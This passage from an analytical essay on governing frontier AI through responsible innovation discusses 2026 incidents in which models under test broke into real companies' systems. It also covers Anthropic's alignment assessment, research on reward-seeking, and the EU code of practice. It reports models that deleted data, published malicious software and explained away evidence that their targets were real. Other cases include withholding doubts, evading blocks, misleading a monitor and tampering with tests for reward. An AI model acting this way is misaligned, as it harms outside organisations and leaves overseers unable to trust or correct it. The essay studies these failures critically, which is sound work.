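OpenAI is now rewriting its framework too, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The company wants to cover training and deployment together and says it will involve outside organisations. Revision makes sense because nobody had any experience with a Critical model when OpenAI wrote the 2025 version. But changing the rules just as a model reaches the threshold is also risky, because that is when the company would gain the most from loosening them.

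### Doubts among the staff

Some of the people closest to the models don't trust the process. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. The report does not establish how many employees hold each view, but these employees would normally gain from a release.

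The employees who want training to stop are raising the question of purpose, which the frameworks leave out. Others are debating whether to restrict future models to internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about that. Internal use prevents misuse by customers, but a misaligned model could still damage the company's systems or interfere with the training of its successor. Outsiders would also learn less about such a model. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could report the problem to OpenAI and the board committee but could not publish the finding.

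## AI models that broke into real systems during tests: misalignment as a test of the framework

A model can also harm outsiders during testing, before its release. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

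In each test, a model got a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

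In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs, and took and deleted data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
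| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

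Other developers had used Irregular too. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. These short company statements give much less detail about the models' behaviour than Anthropic's account, which came with a transcript of the Mythos 5 run.

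### Why Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. In September it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued a narrow task even when this could cause harm.

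Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. Only 1 percent of Mythos 5's steps during the run clearly stated that the evidence probably came from real systems.

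Researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. The steady rate is good evidence against an honest mistake, because a model that was simply mistaken should have acted outside the exercise less often once it recognized that its target might be real.

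In these four cases Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. This finding does not cover a separate incident that AISI reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. One result suggests that the model did not always disclose its doubts. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers, and in 27 percent when they described the question as a private note. Withholding a doubt is less serious than hiding an action, but it matters to anyone who relies on a model's account of itself. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

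### How training can produce such behaviour

Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the grader can only score what it checks, so if a programming task is broken and the only way to pass is to tamper with the tests, tampering earns the reward and honestly reporting the problem does not. After enough tasks like this, a model may learn to pursue the reward instead of what its developers wanted.

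This is hard to detect, because a model that acts to get a high score from its grader and one that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards good conduct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

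| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer who tested the late version only when it expected a reward for honesty would have seen a model that usually kept its word. The experiment shows how misalignment can develop, but it doesn't directly explain the break-ins, because it used unreleased versions of an older model with implanted beliefs, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

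*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the break-ins, in which the company trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies, and it behaved much worse than it had before the training. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did. The milder biased reasoning that Anthropic saw during training did not become more common as training went on. Many training tasks are simulations, so Anthropic's models may also have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

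### What the four dimensions would have asked

A team that took anticipation seriously would have asked what a model would do if the sealed environment turned out to be open, or if the exercise had no solution. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the companies had not anticipated the incidents better or monitored their models in real time. Anthropic concedes that it had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

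Participants in a scenario workshop could have thought of such an exercise, but only a technical test could show how a particular model would respond and how widely models from the same company would differ. When Anthropic later built the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

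Reflexivity would have meant questioning the assumption that an exercise full of invented companies could not hurt anyone. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An outsider who asked what everybody was taking for granted might well have noticed this gap. But discussion would probably not have exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses AI to review what models have done. When Anthropic tried the system on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, which misled the monitor. When researchers removed that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 percent.

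Inclusion is harder to apply here, because nobody knew beforehand which companies' systems the models would enter. The people who run public software repositories could still have had a say in how AI companies conduct such tests, and lawmakers could have asked how soon victims and the public would hear about an accident. In a letter that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, and refused to accept misconfiguration as an excuse. Unlike people affected by diffuse harm, the organisations that Anthropic reached could not have described what was happening to them, because they didn't know until Anthropic's technical search found it.

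For responsiveness, somebody should have been able to stop a test while it was running, but nobody intervened during runs that involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the problem. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, state the exercise's limits explicitly and monitor it live.

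Experiments are still needed to find out which corrections work. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Retraining can give false reassurance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model on examples of good conduct in situations like those in a test, which reduced its misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also gave reasons for the good conduct reduced it to about 3 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a company could improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

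### A technology that acts

RRI treats technology as something that people and institutions shape, so its methods are designed to influence them. For example, a visitor can persuade a scientist to reconsider, and a funder can withhold money. But a misaligned model takes actions that nobody at the company developing it chose. It may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

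The STIR project's visitors got scientists to adjust their work by asking them what they were doing and whom it might affect. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Mythos 5. They paused copies of the run and asked about real-world harm, and when the model said that some was possible, they asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it retracted this and claimed that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 2 percent or less when the researcher asked why it was going ahead. The target was real, so the question made the model's estimate less accurate.

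Scientists rationalise too. But other people can hold a scientist or a company to a public statement, whereas a model has no reputation or job to lose.

### Two meanings of corrigibility

AI safety researchers use "corrigible" to describe how a machine behaves, whereas Collingridge applied it to decisions, to describe the options that people still have.

A technology can accept correction but be impossible to withdraw, or the reverse. Even an obedient language model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. But the US government could get Anthropic's two models withdrawn in June 2026 whether or not they would have accepted correction.

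A company can reverse its decision to use a capable agent only if the agent doesn't prevent it, so corrigibility in Collingridge's sense comes to depend on the agent's own corrigibility. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to evade oversight during the break-ins. But when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with software that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried to get around the blocks, though only in simple ways. This shows that a model can resist correction simply by persisting with its task, without any plan to escape human control. Concluding that people will be unable to stop a future model would be the kind of leap that Nordmann objected to.

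If a model accepts correction, someone must also decide who gets to correct it. A model that always obeys its developer can be kept under the developer's control, but the public may have no more influence than before. RRI is better suited than technical testing to dealing with that problem.

### Haste, incentives and the faulty test

Someone from the RRI tradition could reply that people caused these incidents. They left the connection open, and Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on keeping it closed as its single layer of defence. In the spring of 2026 it was also producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the task sets it was using. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

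The best evidence for this reply is a decision about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, only one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not legitimately succeed. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic thought customers would prefer it too, and chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual degree of misalignment. An RRI stage gate is meant for decisions like this, where the people choosing have a commercial reason to prefer one option.

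The reply is right that the companies were responsible, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. But a faulty set-up doesn't explain everything. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw, so nobody had left that connection open by mistake. Models also reacted differently to the same kind of error. Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

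Even a more careful panel would probably not have chosen the other version of Mythos 5. The difference in test scores was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, and there was weak evidence that the omitted tasks made models lazy. A panel with no product to sell might have given more weight to the small decline in alignment, but it would have had the same inconclusive results. More time and less commercial pressure would have helped mainly by letting Anthropic develop tests that could tell the two versions apart.

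## Outside participation: the EU code for general-purpose AI and public consultations on model behaviour

Anthropic alone decided which version of Mythos 5 to sell. People outside the AI companies have had two main ways to influence such decisions. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and about 2,000 people have answered questions from Anthropic or OpenAI about how a model should behave.

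### How the code came about

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks from the models' high capabilities. The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and the code explains in detail how to meet them.

Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains that a company can show it complies with the AI Act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with catastrophic risk.

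The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the result, they included a co-founder of the UK's AISI, a professor who works on testing models, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the technology policy specialist Marietje Schaake.

Companies, academics and civil society groups commented in writing on three drafts. They had about two weeks for the first. The second came out shortly before Christmas 2024, with comments due on 15 January, and the chairs warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might not yet have worked on the passages they had left unchanged. A timetable like this favours organisations with large legal departments, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how much influence most of them had. The companies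 that would have to follow the code also had separate workshops with the chairs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry shaped the code significantly and that companies keep considerable discretion over how to carry it out.

The drafts changed in ways that matter for catastrophic risk. The first listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and civil society groups protested. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped performance indicators, which would have made compliance easier to measure, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. It contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models, while the final safety chapter has ten. This doesn't necessarily mean the code became weaker, because drafters can merge commitments.

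### What the safety chapter requires

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every company covered by it must assess:

- *Weapons*: the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
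- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Samwald and colleagues list misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes of losing control. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, using a longer list that includes discrimination, privacy and the environment. The code therefore still covers diffuse social harm, but a company can decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, whereas it must always consider loss of control.

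For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm might occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand, adding a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep the model off the market or recall it.

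This is very close to the companies' own safety frameworks, but the code adds checks that a company can't quietly drop. The company must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and when that judgement would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. The executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days.

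Outside evaluators gain some rights too. Once a model is on the market, the company must normally give them free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rights, like Transluce's right to publish, don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Unlike the SPICE team, the company writes the criteria, applies them to its own work and then justifies the result to the AI Office.

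The public has a very small part in this. A company's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, so a company could comply by stating that they have no influence. Companies may also choose from a list of eight ways to gather information, which starts with web searches and ends with interviews with lay people and community consultations.

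### A comparison with the nanotechnology code

| | Nanotechnology code, 2008 | Safety chapter for AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A recommendation with no binding law behind it | Voluntary, but a way of complying with a binding law |
| Who should follow it | Governments, funders and thousands of researchers | The few companies with the most advanced models |
| Main risks | Toxic particles, loss of public trust, violations of rights | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation |
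| Who enforces it | Nobody | The AI Office enforces the law behind it |
| Part for the public | A principle that everyone with a stake can take part in decisions | Optional consultation |

The AI code is stronger in almost every respect except the last. It is also much easier to supervise, because it covers a few companies that all know about the rules, while the other code covered thousands of laboratories, many of which had never heard of it.

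There is little sign that RRI shaped the safety chapter. Its commitments never mention RRI, and its vocabulary of safety margins, near misses and root causes comes from safety engineering. Much of the rest comes from company practice. METR wrote a sample framework by combining the code's third draft with the common elements of existing company policies, which shows how similar the draft and the policies were. The chapter also calls for scenarios and invokes the precautionary principle, but the EU had applied that principle long before RRI existed. The drafters took something like anticipation and responsiveness from sources other than RRI, and left inclusion mostly to the companies.

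### Who signed, and what the EU has enforced

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. All these companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

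The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before then, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

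Its first test came immediately, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two weeks earlier. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

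In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the EU has not fined anyone or withdrawn a model.

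It may not have the authority to go much further in these cases. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to the break-ins, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Companies that signed the code agreed to manage risks throughout a model's development, but the code is a way of complying with the Act and can't easily create duties that the Act excludes. If the exemption covers testing, the EU will have little power over models at the stage when they broke into other organisations' systems.

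Even if the Commission wins, it will rely heavily on what companies report. Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power for itself.

Members of the public can now complain to the AI Office, and people who work with AI companies can report violations confidentially. The Act's Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society advise the Commission, elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe in November 2026 to represent non-commercial views. These channels help outsiders enforce existing rules but don't give anyone a say in whether a company should build a more powerful model.

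### When companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that studies public participation in technology, to find out what rules Americans would choose for a chatbot. They recruited about 1,000 adults representative of the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where users vote on short statements and can add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements that attracted many votes were uncontroversial, but the software identified two groups with somewhat different views.

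Anthropic removed duplicates and statements it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. It turned the popular statements that remained into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible. The resulting model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

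Customers never used that model, but one of the public's principles, about being understanding and accessible to people with disabilities, became part of Claude 3's constitution in 2024. This is a modest result from more than a thousand proposals, but most of the exercises in nanotechnology produced no traceable result.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others as they were.

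Both companies kept the final decision and asked only how a model should behave. Neither invited participants to decide how capable the next model should be, what risk of losing control of it was tolerable, or whether to build it. A participant could write on Polis that Anthropic should stop training larger models, but the company could not have turned that into a constitutional rule, because a constitution tells a model how to choose between possible responses.

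Consulting the public about model behaviour also does little to address misalignment. Public input can improve the rules a company wants its model to follow, but whether the model follows them depends on its training, and Mythos 5 shows that a model may not follow them.

### What people want when purpose is open to question

Surveys give some idea of how people would answer the questions the companies didn't ask, but the results depend on the wording. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, half of the Americans surveyed were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The question measures mood, and someone worried about AI could still want companies to develop it quickly.

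In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That is closer to a judgement about policy, but it leaves out what people would give up for a slower pace. Gallup had included a trade-off in 2025, when it asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. But slower development was the only drawback of the rules that the question mentioned, and fewer people might have chosen them if Gallup had also mentioned delayed medicines or a Chinese lead.

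The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking about purpose when it surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about AI that surpasses human abilities. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent favoured the fast, largely unregulated development already under way. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the 64 percent combines people who would accept such systems under strict conditions with people who would never accept them. But even if the survey was off by a wide margin, support for the companies' actual course would still be very low.

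A citizens' assembly gives people time to hear evidence and change their minds, whereas most people answer a survey in seconds. Early in 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about AI. This is much closer than a survey to what RRI means by inclusion. However, the residents discussed AI in general and advised politicians who had no direct control over what the leading companies built.

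### What participation can and cannot settle

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of losing control of a new model at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. A citizens' assembly can't find out which group is right, and voting wouldn't make either estimate more accurate. Its members can ask what each group assumed, though, and they might notice something that both groups take for granted.

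They can decide whether either risk is worth taking. Some might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for a model that would speed up cancer research but refuse it for one that mainly writes software faster. The people who would bear the risk also have a claim to be consulted, because investors and customers receive most of the early gains, while a catastrophe could affect everyone. By this standard, both company exercises had the wrong scope, and even with the right scope, 1,000 Americans couldn't have consented for the rest of the world.

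The EU code already separates the two kinds of question by having a company estimate the probability and severity of a harm before it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But Samwald and colleagues suggest consulting lay people only on the first step, as a source of information about a model's effects. Lay people have most to contribute to the second step, which the code leaves to the company.

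One objection is that the subject is too technical even for this, because people who don't understand how a model could escape control may accept or reject the risk for bad reasons. Experts should explain the evidence, but the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in 1976 that non-specialists could make sensible rules for genetic research after a few months of hearings. Experts also bring their own priorities. Bareis and colleagues cite Bengio's appointment as an example of how warnings of catastrophe have influenced policy. Different chairs might well have produced a different list of risks, given that few AI researchers in the University College London survey named loss of control or extinction as their main worry. The break-ins of 2026 make it hard to argue that loss of control should have been left out, but the choice of risks was partly a matter of judgement.

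Secrecy is a harder problem. A company can't show a public panel how its model helps to make a pathogen or break into a network, and it won't want to reveal its plans to competitors. For many decisions, a summary would be enough for the panel to judge how much risk to accept, provided that someone independent had checked it against the full evidence so that the panel wasn't relying on the company's word. The AI Office receives unredacted reports and could in principle check the summaries, although a unit of 36 people would struggle to do so for every major model.

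Companies can also consult people for show. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) sets out a scale that runs from consultation, which resembles ordinary user research, through inclusion, where outsiders influence the product, to collaboration, where they help to decide its scope and purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the middle of that scale, since participants changed a few rules but had no say over purpose. Those changes still matter, because each company altered a document that affects how millions of people experience its models. But neither exercise asked about the risks of the company's next model, so it would be misleading to present the results as public consent to them.

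## How the approach could be adapted to frontier AI

If Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the public how much risk their next models should carry, neither company would have had a procedure for using the answer to decide whether to train a model or stop. Researchers have proposed parts of such a procedure, some borrowed from biology and aviation and others from RRI.

### Dual-use rules for language models

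In 2007 US biosecurity advisers listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, such as making a pathogen easier to spread. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, reworded the list for AI. They replaced the category of experiments that disrupt immunity with language models that outpace watermarks, fact-checking and society's other defences against false content. They
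 replaced the category of changes that make a pathogen resist treatment or escape detection with model behaviour that nobody can predict or detect.

To decide whether a technology should come under such rules, Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest asking whether it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. They don't think a possible bad use is enough. Criminals use kitchen knives, for example, but it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible.

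That is a good test, but the reworded categories don't apply it. They describe what language models in general can do, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole should count as dual-use research of concern. The biological list was useful because most experiments were not on it, so reviewers could concentrate on the few that were. If every large model qualifies, reviewers still don't know which ones to hold back. Capability thresholds are better for this because they separate a model that can write a misleading article from one that can break into a hospital's network.

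The proposal also deals poorly with misalignment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that the agency people see in AI systems is only a projection. That may be right, but Mythos 5 still got into a security company's database. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want to share responsibility along the chain from developer to user, which makes sense for misuse. But a break-in during testing involves no user, only the developer and perhaps a contractor.

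### Setting the acceptable risk first

Company safety frameworks usually start from a dangerous capability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the amount of harm society is willing to accept, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which specialises in managing AI risk.

The risk tolerance is the amount of risk considered acceptable, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Developers break each path to harm into steps, and experts estimate the likelihood of each step. From this analysis, developers derive a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is (for example, its score on a hacking test), and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The risk tolerance and the risk indicator together determine the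 minimum standard for the safeguards. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on the hacking test Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. If the company can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

The order matters because a company that starts with its existing safeguards is choosing a risk tolerance without telling anyone. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have had to set in advance the lowest refusal rate at which it would release Astra.

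The comparison with aviation also shows how far behind AI is. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues give, as one sample tolerance for AI, a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which comes to 65 percent over ten years. The figure is only an illustration, but an aviation regulator would not accept a risk that high. Aviation regulators can also check their estimates against a long record of flights and accidents, whereas Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to link an AI model's test scores to real harm.

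They think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want companies to publish their own tolerances and consult the public about them. RRI has the most to add on how to involve the public in these decisions.

### Responsible innovation for civilian AI

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) make the broadest claim for RRI in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. They conclude that responsible innovation can address the full range of AI risks, because its methods don't depend on any particular technology or danger. Their report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, draws on discussions with more than 200 experts.

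The history of RRI doesn't support such a broad claim. Hundreds of NeurIPS authors wrote about the consequences of their work, but loss of control did not emerge as a theme. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that a team that considers only one set of risks won't automatically deal with the others. But they class misuse as an established risk and loss of control as a speculative one, partly because the second depended on AI continuing to improve as fast as it recently had. AI did keep improving that fast, and within a year models had broken into real organisations' systems. Their advice to work on known and speculative risks at the same time has held up much better than their classification.

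They also found that many organisations couldn't carry out a demanding procedure. Small companies said dual-use concerns were rarely a priority, and asked for checklists and basic ways to screen customers. Many university review boards act only when a researcher consults them. A full set of decision gates therefore makes sense only for the few companies that train the largest models.

Andrew Maynard, a former physicist at Arizona State University, worked on nanotechnology safety for the US government in the early 2000s. In *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* (The Conversation, 2023), he and a colleague credit nanotechnology's wide consultation with helping the field to thrive, and complain that American politicians were mostly consulting technical experts and the heads of AI companies about AI. But Maynard helped organise the nanotechnology consultation, and the European code had a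 much less impressive record.

Andrew Maynard has since become less confident that the old methods of responsible innovation are fast enough. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week, Andrew Maynard, Tech Transitions Expert*, he worries about "the futility of matching responsible innovation processes that can take years" to a technology in which a month might be decisive. He gives the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill a beaker at midnight. The beaker is half full at 11:59, so anyone who waits until then to act has one minute left.

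Maynard recommends "agile regulation", which would keep pace with the industry and learn from it. This is still a goal, and someone has to decide who regulates and by what criteria. He also wants companies to look for "orphan risks", which they neglect because dealing with them brings no obvious return. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 fits this description fairly well, since customers were not asking for slightly better alignment scores. ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) quotes Maynard as saying that "we cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI" and can only steer it. Even if he is right about the technology as a whole, steering it requires someone to be able to stop a particular model.

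### A worked example

Suppose a company called Tarn wants to train a model using ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Tarn, its regulator and all the numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of a procedure could fit together.

Two months before training, Tarn tells the regulator what the model is for, who will gain from it and whether a smaller model would do. It also holds a scenario workshop with its own engineers, outside security researchers and people who run hospital networks and public software repositories. Before they discard any scenario as implausible, they must record how bad it would be and whether anyone could recover from it. They keep three:

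- A criminal uses the finished model to shut down hospital networks.
- During training, an AI agent gets out of a test environment and damages other organisations' systems.
- Tarn puts the model to work on its successor, and it interferes with the training so that people can't correct later models.

The list is bound to be incomplete. Boulanin and colleagues recall that OpenAI prepared for people to use its early language models for malware and misleading political content, but found that people also used them for racist role play and spam promoting a dubious medical product. Outside testers therefore also look for dangers that nobody has listed.

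Once a year, 120 people chosen by lot meet for three weekends, hear from experts who disagree, and set a public limit on the risk the whole industry may impose. They accept a 1 in 200 chance per year of damage that exceeds $500 million but could eventually be repaired. The regulator divides this equally among five developers, so Tarn, one of the five, is allowed 1 in 1,000. If each developer had used the full 1 in 200, the total would have been about 1 in 40.

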